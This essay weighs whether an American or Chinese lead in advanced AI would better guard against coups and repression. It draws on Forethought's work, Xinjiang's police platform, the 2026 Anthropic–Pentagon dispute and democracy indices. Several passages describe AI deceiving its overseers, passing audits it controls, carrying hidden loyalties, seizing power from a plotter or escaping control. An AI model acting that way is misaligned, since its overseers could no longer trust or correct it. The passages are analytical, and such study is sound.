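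A president and the courts may also disagree about who is acting legally, and an AI trained to follow the law would then need some way to choose between them. Training it to defer to the supreme court would let the judges stage a coup. They can't do that today because soldiers would ignore a court that claimed to run the country. *AI 2027* suggests that military AI could stay out of such a crisis and leave it to human soldiers, which works only if the army still has enough of them.

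In China the courts answer to the party, so AI that followed the law would do little to limit the party. Senior leaders might still accept a rule that military AI obeys only several of them acting together, because each has reason to fear a colleague with sole command. The rule would not protect the public if those leaders agreed to use the AI against it.

Sharing access raises a similar problem. The United States could give members of Congress from both parties, independent auditors and allied governments access to the strongest systems. Forethought proposes sharing strategic advice widely, giving hacking tools first to defenders of critical systems, and keeping weapons design within a few government bodies that oversee one another. China has no opposition party to include, but it could divide access among several companies, ministries and army commands so that none has a monopoly.

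Audits for hidden loyalties may be the easiest safeguard for both governments to accept, because neither wants an army that secretly serves a company executive or a foreign spy. Auditors would need to examine a model's internal workings, its training data and the code used to train it. The Chinese government could probably order a company to give auditors this access more easily than the American government. But an official auditor in either country would be reluctant to expose a loyalty to the head of government, though an American auditor could at least go to Congress, the courts or the press.

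An audit also needs a trustworthy auditor. In *AI 2027*, American diplomats warn Chinese leaders that China's AI is deceiving them, and offer tests to check it. The Chinese have older models run the tests, and the AI passes, perhaps because it has long been in charge of security at the data centres. A country with a single AI project would be especially vulnerable, because nobody outside the project would know enough to check its work. Forethought therefore opposes merging AI companies unless the merger is needed to reduce other dangers, such as model theft or a reckless race between them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that any such project prepare for the risk of an internal power grab.

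A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that many people would seize power only if it were easy, and that leaders who do not know who would win a power struggle have reason to prevent one. This argument is more persuasive for the United States, where presidents leave office and their opponents inherit their powers. A Chinese leader who already controls the party and the army can better predict who would win, and so has less reason to prevent a struggle.

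### Whether a coup would still need people

Forethought may overstate how quickly AI could replace human cooperation. Software can spread in weeks, but robots have to be built in factories, and armies are slow to trust new equipment. Even in *AI 2027*, which assumes very fast progress, the robot army of May 2028 is much smaller than the human ones. According to a note added later, 2027 had been the writers' single most likely year for AGI, and their median estimates were somewhat later. Forethought accepts that full automation would not happen overnight and that armies would be cautious.

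*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that concentrated power alone does not show that people would be permanently disempowered, and that anyone who predicts this has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Human soldiers, officials and engineers are one of those means as long as they still do most of the work.

Forethought replies that a plotter does not need to replace everybody. Coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. Partial automation could therefore be enough, particularly if the plotters could disable the systems used by the rest of the army or convince its officers that the coup had already succeeded. A head of government who gradually weakened the courts and the legislature might not need any robots. Cheap AI labour could help such a leader enforce the law selectively against opponents,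 which would otherwise take many willing officials.

A few battalions can seize power only if the rest of the army stands aside, and in a mature democracy it usually would not. An American company executive with a small robot force would still face a large human army. A president or a Chinese party leader already has lawful command of the army and needs AI only to make refusal to obey orders less of a threat, which could happen gradually, one department at a time. The army's likely resistance is therefore a good reason to worry less about a sudden coup by a company, but it offers much less reassurance about leaders who already hold office.

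Anyone who replaces people with AI also has to trust the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about Forethought's report, argued that an attempted coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power, because the plotter could not easily use humans to control them during the coup. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless or desperate one might go ahead anyway. Forethought agrees that such a coup could succeed for a while before the AI systems took power from the plotter.

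## China: the record in Xinjiang and forecasts of a Chinese-led future

A coup that relies on AI is still hypothetical, but the Chinese government has already used computers to help police detain a large part of a population in Xinjiang, a north-western region of about 26 million people. About 45 percent of them are Uyghurs, who are mostly Sunni Muslims, and 42 percent are Han Chinese, the country's majority. China's surveillance has gone furthest there, so Xinjiang gives the best evidence of how the party-state treats people it distrusts when it has the technology to watch them.

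The CCP has ruled China since 1949. The ministry that runs the police answers only to the party and does not have to disclose its surveillance, according to Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). When mass detention began in Xinjiang in 2017, people there had no independent court or newspaper to turn to. In March 2018, President Xi Jinping scrapped the term limits that would have required a new president to take over by a fixed date. Human Rights Watch took this as a sign that he meant to rule indefinitely.

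### How the police platform chose people

Police in Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), supplied by a subsidiary of the state-owned military contractor CETC. Officials send it information and receive tasks from it through a phone app. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineer the November 2017 version. They could examine the app's menus and source code but not the central system, so some of what outsiders believe about the platform is inferred.

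The platform draws on street cameras, some of which recognise faces, and on devices that pick up the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. It also receives data from checkpoints and apparently from parcel deliveries, and it monitors electricity use and visits to petrol stations. Officials add what they learn on home visits, including a person's exact height and the colour of their car. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents, and since 2016 they have required officials to stay regularly in Muslim families' homes. Police have also collected DNA, fingerprints and iris scans from residents aged 12 to 65. They can link all these records to a person through the national identity number.

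The platform alerts officials to behaviour it classes as abnormal, which can include using someone else's phone, using more electricity than normal, or leaving one's home area without police permission. The app labels 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many of the virtual private networks people use to get around censorship. Avoiding the front door, not mixing with the neighbours, and preaching the Quran without authorisation also count as suspicious. A relative's new phone number can be enough to start an investigation. Most of the non-religious criteria could apply to people of any faith or ethnic group.

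None of this requires very advanced AI. Much of the platform seems to follow simple rules, such as telling officials to investigate anyone driving a car registered to someone else. Human Rights Watch could not tell how far the central system used anything more complex. People did the rest of the work, and one official wrote that it left colleagues with red, tired eyes. The app scored officials on their tasks, and those the authorities considered disloyal, especially members of ethnic minorities, risked detention themselves. This fits Forethought's point that repression needs many people to cooperate, but it also shows that a government can use software to enforce their cooperation long before it can replace them.

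Internal bulletins from 2017, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published two years later, show how often an alert led to detention. The Irish Times' *China Cables* reports that in six days that June the platform flagged 24,412 people in four parts of southern Xinjiang. After checks, officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and detained another 706 as criminal suspects, together about two-thirds of the total. ICIJ's *About the China Cables investigation* gives the same figure for people sent to "education and training". Hardly any police force could establish within a week that 15,000 people were dangerous.

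Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analysed a leaked list of detainees from Aksu, in western Xinjiang, and concluded that the vast majority of those flagged by a police data platform were detained for lawful, non-violent behaviour. Police had interrogated one of them, Ms T., about a sister who lived abroad. The sister later heard that Ms T., who had been training for a different career, was working in a factory five days a week and could go home only at weekends.

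A similar list from Karakax county gives the reasons for sending 311 people to the centres. The reasons include having too many children, wearing a veil or a beard, and applying for a passport but not leaving the country. In its assessment of Xinjiang, the UN human rights office considered the list highly likely to be authentic (OHCHR 2022).

### The scale of detention and Beijing's reply

The government calls these places Vocational Education and Training Centres and says people were free to join or leave. OHCHR interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge of Xinjiang, including 26 who said they had been detainees or staff in facilities there. None of the former detainees said they could leave, and none had a lawyer. They were generally held for two to eighteen months, without knowing beforehand for how long. Some had to choose their offences from a list of about 75, and others were told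 only that there was a quota to fill. OHCHR found the allegations of torture credible but could not establish how widespread it was.

Nobody outside the government knows how many people passed through the centres. Estimates in 2018 ranged from tens of thousands to more than a million. Researchers working from local records estimated that 10 to 20 percent of minority adults in some counties were in some form of detention in 2017 and 2018. OHCHR concluded that the centres had held a substantial proportion of the region's Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities between 2017 and 2019, but it did not confirm a total.

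The ordinary courts became harsher too. In 2017 they gave 86,655 people sentences of five years or more, over ten times as many as in 2016. Such sentences rose from about 11 percent to 87 percent of the total. The official figures do not show how many of these cases concerned terrorism or how many of the defendants were Uyghurs.

Beijing rejects the accusations. It says that separatists and extremists launched thousands of attacks in Xinjiang between 1990 and the end of 2016, that there have been none since, and that everyone in the centres had "graduated" by December 2019. According to ICIJ, the government dismissed the leaked documents as "pure fabrication and fake news". South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says* reports that China's UN mission denied every violation alleged in the UN assessment. In a 131-page response, China complained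 that the UN had ignored the harm terrorism does to human rights, according to ASIS International's *UN Investigation Finds Human Rights Violations*.

Part of this reply is true. There were deadly attacks, including the bombing of a market in the regional capital, Urumqi, in 2014, and some Uyghurs have fought for armed groups in Syria. But terrorism does not explain why the platform monitored people's use of front doors and electricity, and Human Rights Watch found that many, if not most, of the behaviours it watched for had no clear connection with terrorism. The government also did not formally answer OHCHR's request in March 2021 for data that might have supported its case. OHCHR could not confirm that the centres had closed, and noted that the laws behind them were still in force. It concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

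The detailed evidence about the platform dates from 2017 to 2022, before cheap AI systems could read and summarise ordinary conversations as well as they do now. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the party already uses AI for censorship and for policing minorities, but it is much less clear how far newer models have changed daily police work in Xinjiang. They could change it a lot. In 2017 officials had to follow up the platform's alerts by hand, and Human Rights Watch doubted how long they could keep this up. An AI that could read a suspect's messages and write the case report would remove much of that manual work. In 2019 police elsewhere in China were already planning and installing less intrusive systems with similar basic designs.

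### Whether a secure regime would relax

This record is a good reason to fear the party's present power, but it is not enough to predict what the party would do with a superintelligence. An Australian essayist who supports an American lead has examined that question, partly to check whether the preference came from more than having American friends. The essayist takes a fairly utilitarian view, which judges outcomes by the total wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. That could include trillions of people or digital minds if a superintelligence allowed people to settle space.

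The essayist argues that, on that scale, the persecution of today's minorities is deeply tragic but would hardly affect the total, because almost everyone in a future under the CCP would be culturally Han Chinese. The essayist expects the state to assimilate the minorities or send few of them into space. This argument gives a persecution less weight because it succeeded, which many people will find hard to accept. It also takes too narrow a view of what happened in Xinjiang, because a government that can decide to treat Uyghurs as a threat can do the same to any other group, including ones that do not exist yet.

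The essayist also thinks repression might ease. Governments censor and imprison people largely because they fear losing power. If everyone knew that nobody could overthrow the party, its leaders would have less to fear from a protest or a critical article. They might need to prevent only violence, which tiny drones could do by incapacitating attackers. Daily life could then be somewhat freer than it is in China now. The essayist is far from confident about this, because authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control even when firmly established, and because free speech that cannot change anything may not be worth much.

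Events in Xinjiang make the hopeful forecast harder to believe. The government says the attacks had stopped by the end of 2016, yet the wave of detentions began in April 2017. Beijing would presumably say that its crackdown has kept the attacks from resuming. But a government can say this however long the peace lasts, so leaders who reason this way may never feel safe enough to end the crackdown.

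Technology also lowers the economic cost of repression. Under Mao Zedong, who led China until 1976, police could detain people for leaving the place where they were registered to live. Most of these controls lapsed after 1979, when economic reform set off mass migration and the economy came to depend on workers who could move. Human Rights Watch found that Xinjiang's checkpoints and databases allow the authorities to bring back Mao-era control over people they distrust while other workers travel largely as they please. Surveillance has thus removed much of the economic cost of strict control, and a superintelligence would probably remove most of the rest. Whether repression eased would then depend on what the leaders wanted, and leaders who valued conformity for its own sake could enforce it with little harm to the economy.

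The party has intervened in private life for reasons other than fear of revolt, as it did with the one-child policy. Its effect on the birth rate is disputed, because births had fallen from about 6 per woman in 1970 to 2.7 in 1977, before the policy began. One defender of an American lead found the policy alarming mainly because the government thought it had the right to decide how many children people could have. Making the party more secure through superintelligence would not remove that attitude. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) found serious indications that officials in Xinjiang had enforced birth control in a coercive and discriminatory way.

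### How well people might live

The party's economic record since Mao is much better. In the late 1970s China's income per head was a fraction of the average in sub-Saharan Africa. Since then China has nearly ended child malnutrition and eliminated malaria. Both remain widespread in India, which was richer than China in the 1970s. China's growth shows that a party responsible for disastrous policies can learn to run an economy well. One-party rule may not have been necessary for that growth, since South Korea and Taiwan also grew very fast, and South Korea continued to do so as a democracy.

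The essayist expects the average person in a CCP-led future to live fairly well, partly for economic reasons. Central planning has usually worked badly because no office could gather and process what millions of buyers and sellers know. A superintelligence might plan well enough to avoid another Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign that led to mass famine. One reader replied that AI would also make the economy more complicated, so markets might still be better. Another expected many AI systems with the same values to share the decisions, because this would waste the least. Such an economy could be as efficient as a market but lack its variety of people and aims.

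High average welfare is compatible with terrible treatment of some people. State media reported that 2.3 million people in Xinjiang escaped poverty between 2014 and 2018, a period that includes the first two years of mass detention. The forecast also depends on the party continuing to care about citizens whose work it no longer needed. The essayist thinks it probably would, but is less sure that the party would do so than that the American government would, because people without a vote have no way to insist on it.

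### The argument from moral reflection

The essayist prefers an American lead mainly because it would make continued moral progress more likely. Over the past few centuries, people have come to take more account of the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. A really good future probably requires more changes of this kind, including some that would seem very strange today, and they are more likely where people can argue for unpopular ideas. A comfortable society that has to follow one leader's doctrine could still get something important permanently wrong, such as how to treat digital minds.

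A small difference in probability can decide this argument. Suppose a pleasant but stagnant future has a value of 1 and the best possible future a value of 1,000. If pluralism raises the chance of the best future from 1 percent to 2 percent, and the stagnant future happens otherwise, the expected value rises from about 11 to about 21. That increase is about ten times the value of the stagnant future. The numbers are invented, but someone who accepts similar ones can concede a lot about welfare under the CCP and still strongly prefer the United States. The conclusion then depends very little on Xinjiang. Anyone who doubts that one good future could be a thousand times better than another would have to base the preference mainly on human rights and the danger of cruelty.

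The evidence that the West is better at moral progress is mixed. The essayist points out that most of the moral changes in recent centuries began there and that academic moral philosophy is stronger there. Americans give 1.44 percent of national income to charity and the Chinese 0.03 percent, although the essayist puts little weight on this. Many Chinese people expect families or the government to do what charities do elsewhere. One commenter mentions the Mohists, an ancient Chinese school that valued equality and the greatest good long before the Western utilitarians did. The essayist also admits that American factory farming is awful and that concern for animals may simply come with wealth.

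Taiwan is better evidence because it shares much of the mainland's cultural heritage but has democratic institutions. The essayist judges it much more liberal and pluralistic than the mainland, and more open to moral and institutional change. Taiwan shows that a Chinese society can be liberal, though one small country cannot prove that institutions explain the whole difference. Taiwan's example also makes figures on charity or national character less relevant. If institutions matter most, people should compare the institutions each country would still have after superintelligence arrives.

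### Whether Western pluralism would survive

One commenter was torn but might slightly prefer a future dominated by the CCP, despite their family's history with the party. They doubted that the Western model of government would outlast AGI, wherever AGI came from. Power might become concentrated, or groups within the West might break away to found self-sufficient colonies with vast computing power and their own rules. The essayist wants variety because it helps people discover better values, but if every group could act on its values without outside interference, more variety would also make it more likely that at least one group did something monstrous. The commenter still considered both futures incredibly risky.

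This is a serious problem for the argument from moral reflection, which depends on open debate continuing after the technology arrives. A small committee like the one in *AI 2027* would not provide that, even if all its members were American. The commenter's doubt is a reason to be less sure of the American advantage, but by itself it is no reason to think China would do better. To think a CCP-led future would be better, one would have to believe that central control would prevent more cruelty than it caused.

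The commenter's other reason was that Westerners seemed more likely to believe, on religious grounds, that some people deserve eternal punishment, which a superintelligence could inflict. A cross-cultural online survey suggests the opposite. It asked, for example, whether respondents would create a system that made deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. About 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed such statements, compared with about 10 to 14 percent of Americans. Under the main definition, respondents counted only if they agreed with a statement about hell, chose "forever" as the duration and said that at least 1 percent of people deserved it.

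Data quality is a problem. The researchers kept only 1,084 of almost 3,000 participants, after removing those who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave invalid birth years or gave figures that did not add up. On one question, a quarter of Chinese respondents in the unfiltered sample appeared to believe that at least 58 percent of all people deserved unbearable pain forever. In the filtered sample the figure was 10 percent. A reader suspected that Chinese participants had answered less carefully on average, in which case some noise probably remained. One of the researchers replied that random answers would rarely meet the definition of consistent endorsement, and that the main results held up without the attention checks.

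Even if the difference is real, it is only a few percentage points among people who answer online surveys, so it is very weak evidence of what a Chinese or American leader would do. The survey undermines the commenter's particular reason for favouring China, but it is not a reason to favour the United States.

### Whether present abuses predict later conduct

Another objection is that the essay treats the values of today's CCP as permanent, although China's leaders have changed their outlook several times in the past century. Mao's successors gave up much of his economic programme within a few years of his death, and Xi has since tightened political control again. Powerful AI could change the party as much as market reform did. If so, the detentions in Xinjiang might be a poor guide to how the party would behave decades later.

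But those changes are reassuring only if leaders can still be replaced, because the largest of them followed a leader's death. Term limits made it easier for China to change course while a leader was alive, but Xi has removed the limit on the presidency. The party could also lose its usual ways of replacing people and policies if AI led to medical advances that greatly extended a leader's life, or if the army's AI obeyed only that leader.

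A commenter from Hong Kong calculated that a democracy with a 99 percent chance of surviving each period has just under a 1 percent chance of surviving 459 periods in a row (0.99⁴⁵⁹). The same is true of a dictatorship with the same odds, so over a long enough time both would probably fall. Superintelligence could break this pattern by raising a regime's chance of surviving each period to almost 100 percent. The values of whoever held power at that moment would then matter much more than those of any past government.

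The party's targets and methods could change with its leaders, but the lack of any check on their choices is more likely to last. When the leadership decided to detain Uyghurs in large numbers, no independent court or newspaper could stop it, and officials who hesitated put themselves at risk. An AI that did those officials' work would remove the chance that some of them might refuse. If a Chinese government with superintelligence chose to be cruel, people inside the country would have very little means of preventing it, though this does not show that it would make that choice.

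The party already pressures some people outside China. Two-thirds of the people OHCHR interviewed said they had suffered intimidation or reprisals, particularly threatening calls and messages. Most of this pressure falls on exiles and their families, so it is weak evidence of how the party would treat foreigners in general.

Human Rights Watch adds that surveillance can also erode democratic institutions, but that independent courts, free media and civil society groups help expose and check it. Those institutions are a stronger reason to prefer an American lead than any difference in national values, provided they can still restrain a government that has powerful AI and wants to use it.

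## The United States: the government's dispute with Anthropic

American courts, journalists and companies can restrain a government with powerful AI only if they are willing to oppose it and the government obeys the courts. A dispute in 2026 offers some of the first evidence on both conditions. Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use its Claude models for two purposes, and the Trump administration tried to stop the government and its contractors from doing business with the company.

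### Two limits and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the relationship was good until late 2025. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets on their own. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could neither see what the military asked Claude to do nor shut the model down.

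In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The first reason is a supplier's warning about its product, but the second implies that some uses may be wrong even if they are legal.

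On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The judge later pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

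Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during a phase-out of up to six months. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence.

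Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the following day. That same morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about their draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### The government's case

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The argument is serious because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law that binds the military, but neither can easily change a private company's terms of use. If every AI supplier added its own rules, a few executives would be making part of the country's defence policy. Amodei himself lists the heads of AI companies among the people who might abuse AI.

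Another complaint was practical. Michael said that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company for permission if they needed an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to depend on such a call during an operation. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. No one disputes that Amodei later told the department he had no objection to that use.

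Michael's memo went further and warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The government offered little evidence for this. Once the military has installed a copy of Claude, Anthropic cannot alter it, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings people cannot fully inspect.

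Michael still defends the label. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He argued that a company with such terms could hardly supply an industry that makes weapons. But those restrictions are much broader than the two the court found Anthropic had insisted on keeping.

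The democratic argument supports the department's right to choose another supplier. Anthropic never disputed that right, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the move. The argument does much less to justify punishing the company in its other business. It also doesn't settle what the law should allow. "All lawful uses" means whatever existing law permits, and Congress wrote much of that law before AI could analyse the records of a whole population. The president and Anthropic were arguing over a gap in the law that Congress, which is also elected, could have closed.

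### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the department had designated it under two laws. One law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier when an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system. In California, Anthropic challenged the use of that law and the wider bans that Trump and Hegseth had announced.

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked those measures. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, described the dispute as a public debate over who should limit military AI, but left the department free to stop using Claude by ordinary lawful means. The administration was complying with the order in April, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*.

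In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Michael's memo was important evidence because it said the risk had grown when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government had also kept working with the company on Mythos, which was odd if it suspected the company of sabotage. Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims but rejected its separation-of-powers argument.

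The other law is broader because it covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system. Challenges under it go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April three judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. In explaining why, they weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

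On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law was meant to cover. Trump had nominated both judges in the majority, and George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, had nominated Henderson.

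The rulings differ in large part because the two laws differ, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* points out. But the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought it was because Anthropic had criticised the government in public, while the appeals court thought it was because Anthropic had refused a contract term. The appeals court also found that the department had skipped a required procedure, but held that this did not change the outcome.

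Both rulings remain in force. The department can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but it cannot enforce the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. The appeals court's ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full appeals court. It argued that the ruling had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, and it was still pending two days later. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court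 to grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number of cases on which to base a forecast.

### What the dispute says about American checks

Forethought's account of coups depends heavily on whether officials would refuse improper orders. Here they mostly complied at once. The federal purchasing and personnel agencies began cutting off Claude on the day of Trump's post, and others followed within a week. State Department staff received a message to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible, "per POTUS" (on the president's orders). Lin later ruled that most of the agencies she considered had acted unlawfully. Switching software is trivial compared with firing on protesters, so this is weak evidence of how officials would behave in a coup. But it does show how quickly an order can take effect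 before anyone checks whether it is legal.

Anthropic's refusal also did not stop the government from getting AI. Hegseth told the company that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included some safety provisions, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. A company's refusal protects the public only if its competitors refuse too or the law prohibits the use. Neither court decided whether the military could use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

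The September ruling could also weaken one of Forethought's safeguards, training AI to put the law above any person. The appeals court held that restrictions trained into a model could make its supplier a security risk, even if the supplier had no access to the model afterwards. The government could answer that no contract authorises a coup, so a model that refused to help with one would not break its terms. But the ruling lets the department treat a supplier as a risk because its model might refuse tasks that the department considers authorised. A developer that wanted military contracts would have a reason to leave out any refusal officials might dislike.

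Even so, Anthropic was able to oppose the government in ways that would be much harder in China. It refused the president, explained why in public, and won an injunction 17 days after suing. Employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, as did retired military officers and 149 former judges. A Chinese company in a similar dispute would have to sue in courts that answer to the Communist Party.

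Anthropic also continued to do well as a business. It joined the Nasdaq on 19 November after raising $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. Most companies could not afford such a loss, or a long lawsuit against the government. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. The right to refuse is therefore real, but a much smaller company might not dare to use it.

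### How far American democracy has declined

One dispute is a small sample, but several organisations try to measure democracy more systematically. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden asks thousands of experts about elections, courts, civil liberties and other institutions. It combines their answers using a statistical model that allows for some experts being harsher than others. On its liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, the United States scored about 0.75 for 2024 and China about 0.04. Analysts at Freedom House, an American research and advocacy group, score each country on 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties. For 2024, they gave the United States 84 out of 100 and China 9.

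Those scores describe the last full year before Trump returned to office. Bright Line Watch, which regularly surveys American political scientists, found that their average rating of American democracy fell from 67 out of 100 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025, a drop of about 18 percent. If the US Freedom House score fell by the same proportion, it would be about 69, still 60 points above China's. Closing the gap would take about five falls of that size.

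These measures all depend on judgement. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that experts may have become more pessimistic without democracy becoming much worse. They looked at things that can be counted, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. That is a good reason to be cautious about small changes in expert scores, but a single country could still be declining rapidly. Freedom House has also long depended on American government grants, which could make it too lenient towards the United States.

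Neither problem probably explains a gap of 75 points. Whatever experts think of either government, China has no competitive national elections and no opposition party that could take power. A bigger limitation is that the indices measure how institutions work today, when people still carry out the courts' orders. The scores therefore support a preference for the United States, but they are little help in predicting how much of its advantage would survive if that changed.

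### The president's idea of a guardrail

By mid-September 2026, the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower development. Trump rejected guardrails and said the only one AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. If the president is the only safeguard, nothing would restrain a president who abused the technology. Amodei holds almost the opposite view, that AI requires limits on governments as well as companies.

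Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to set up internal controls, hire outside auditors and make a committee of its board responsible for oversight (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

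On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New "Super Intelligence" Czar* (2026). Clayton already worked for the president, and the accord's promises apply to companies, not government agencies. Outside auditors might make it harder for an executive to build a secret loyalty into a model, but they would do little about a president who openly demanded a model that put his orders first. A future Congress could make the promises much more useful by turning them into law and extending them to government agencies.

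### Elections and the time before lock-in

People who prefer an American lead can accept most of these criticisms. Their main reply is that voters can replace an American government before its power becomes permanent. A president's term lasts four years, the constitution limits presidents to two elected terms, and voters elect a new House of Representatives every two years. China has no comparable way to remove Xi. They therefore think it is more useful to compare how the two systems replace their leaders than to compare Trump with Xi.

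This is a strong argument if AI develops slowly. A president who spent ten years building unchecked power would have to get through several elections or stop holding them, and either would give opponents time to act.

The argument is weaker if AI develops fast. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, and the next president takes office in January 2029. If the decisive period fell within one term, as it does in *AI 2027*, voters could not replace the president until it was over.

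Frequent elections help only if seizing power takes longer than the time until the next vote. Suppose one leader in four would seize permanent power if AI made that possible. If the technology arrives suddenly, the chance that such a leader is in office is one in four, however often the country holds elections. If seizing power takes six years, a US president who starts on the first day in office has to win re-election or cancel the vote, whereas a Chinese leader faces no such deadline. The odds could differ between the two countries, since voters might choose better leaders than a party does, but that is a separate argument from reversibility.

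A gradual takeover can also damage the elections that are supposed to stop it. A president could use AI to flood voters with propaganda, and the outcome would then depend on whether courts, local election officials and the press could keep the vote fair. Lin's rulings are encouraging because they show a court acting quickly against a president. But the appeals court in Washington was much more willing to defer to the government on national security, and a president could describe almost any use of powerful AI as a national security matter.

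Elections give people outside the United States less protection, because they cannot vote and a new government usually keeps much of the old one's foreign policy. Republicans and Democrats often agree about China, as they did in the House's lopsided vote to restrict Chinese access to American chips. A new president might be more careful about spying on Americans and still use the same systems against other countries.

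Anthropic's own limits also protected Americans more than foreigners. The company prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, but its terms for military users already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The ban on autonomous warfare would protect foreigners too, but Amodei defended it mainly by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough, a reason that would disappear if Claude improved. Americans who fear being watched can support the surveillance limit in court or at the next election, but it would not protect someone like Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, even if the government accepted it.

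## Would Beijing be quicker to stop an AI that escapes control?

Courts and elections limit what people can do with AI, but they are little help against an AI that has stopped obeying people. Anyone who thinks such an AI is the greater danger has reason to favour whichever country would notice it and shut it down sooner. In June 2026 an essayist from a country allied to the United States argued that that country might be China. The essayist had assumed that the CCP must not win, but finished "much more ambivalent". The essayist concluded that China would probably lose the race, but that the world would not be much worse off if it won.

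### A party that fears rivals

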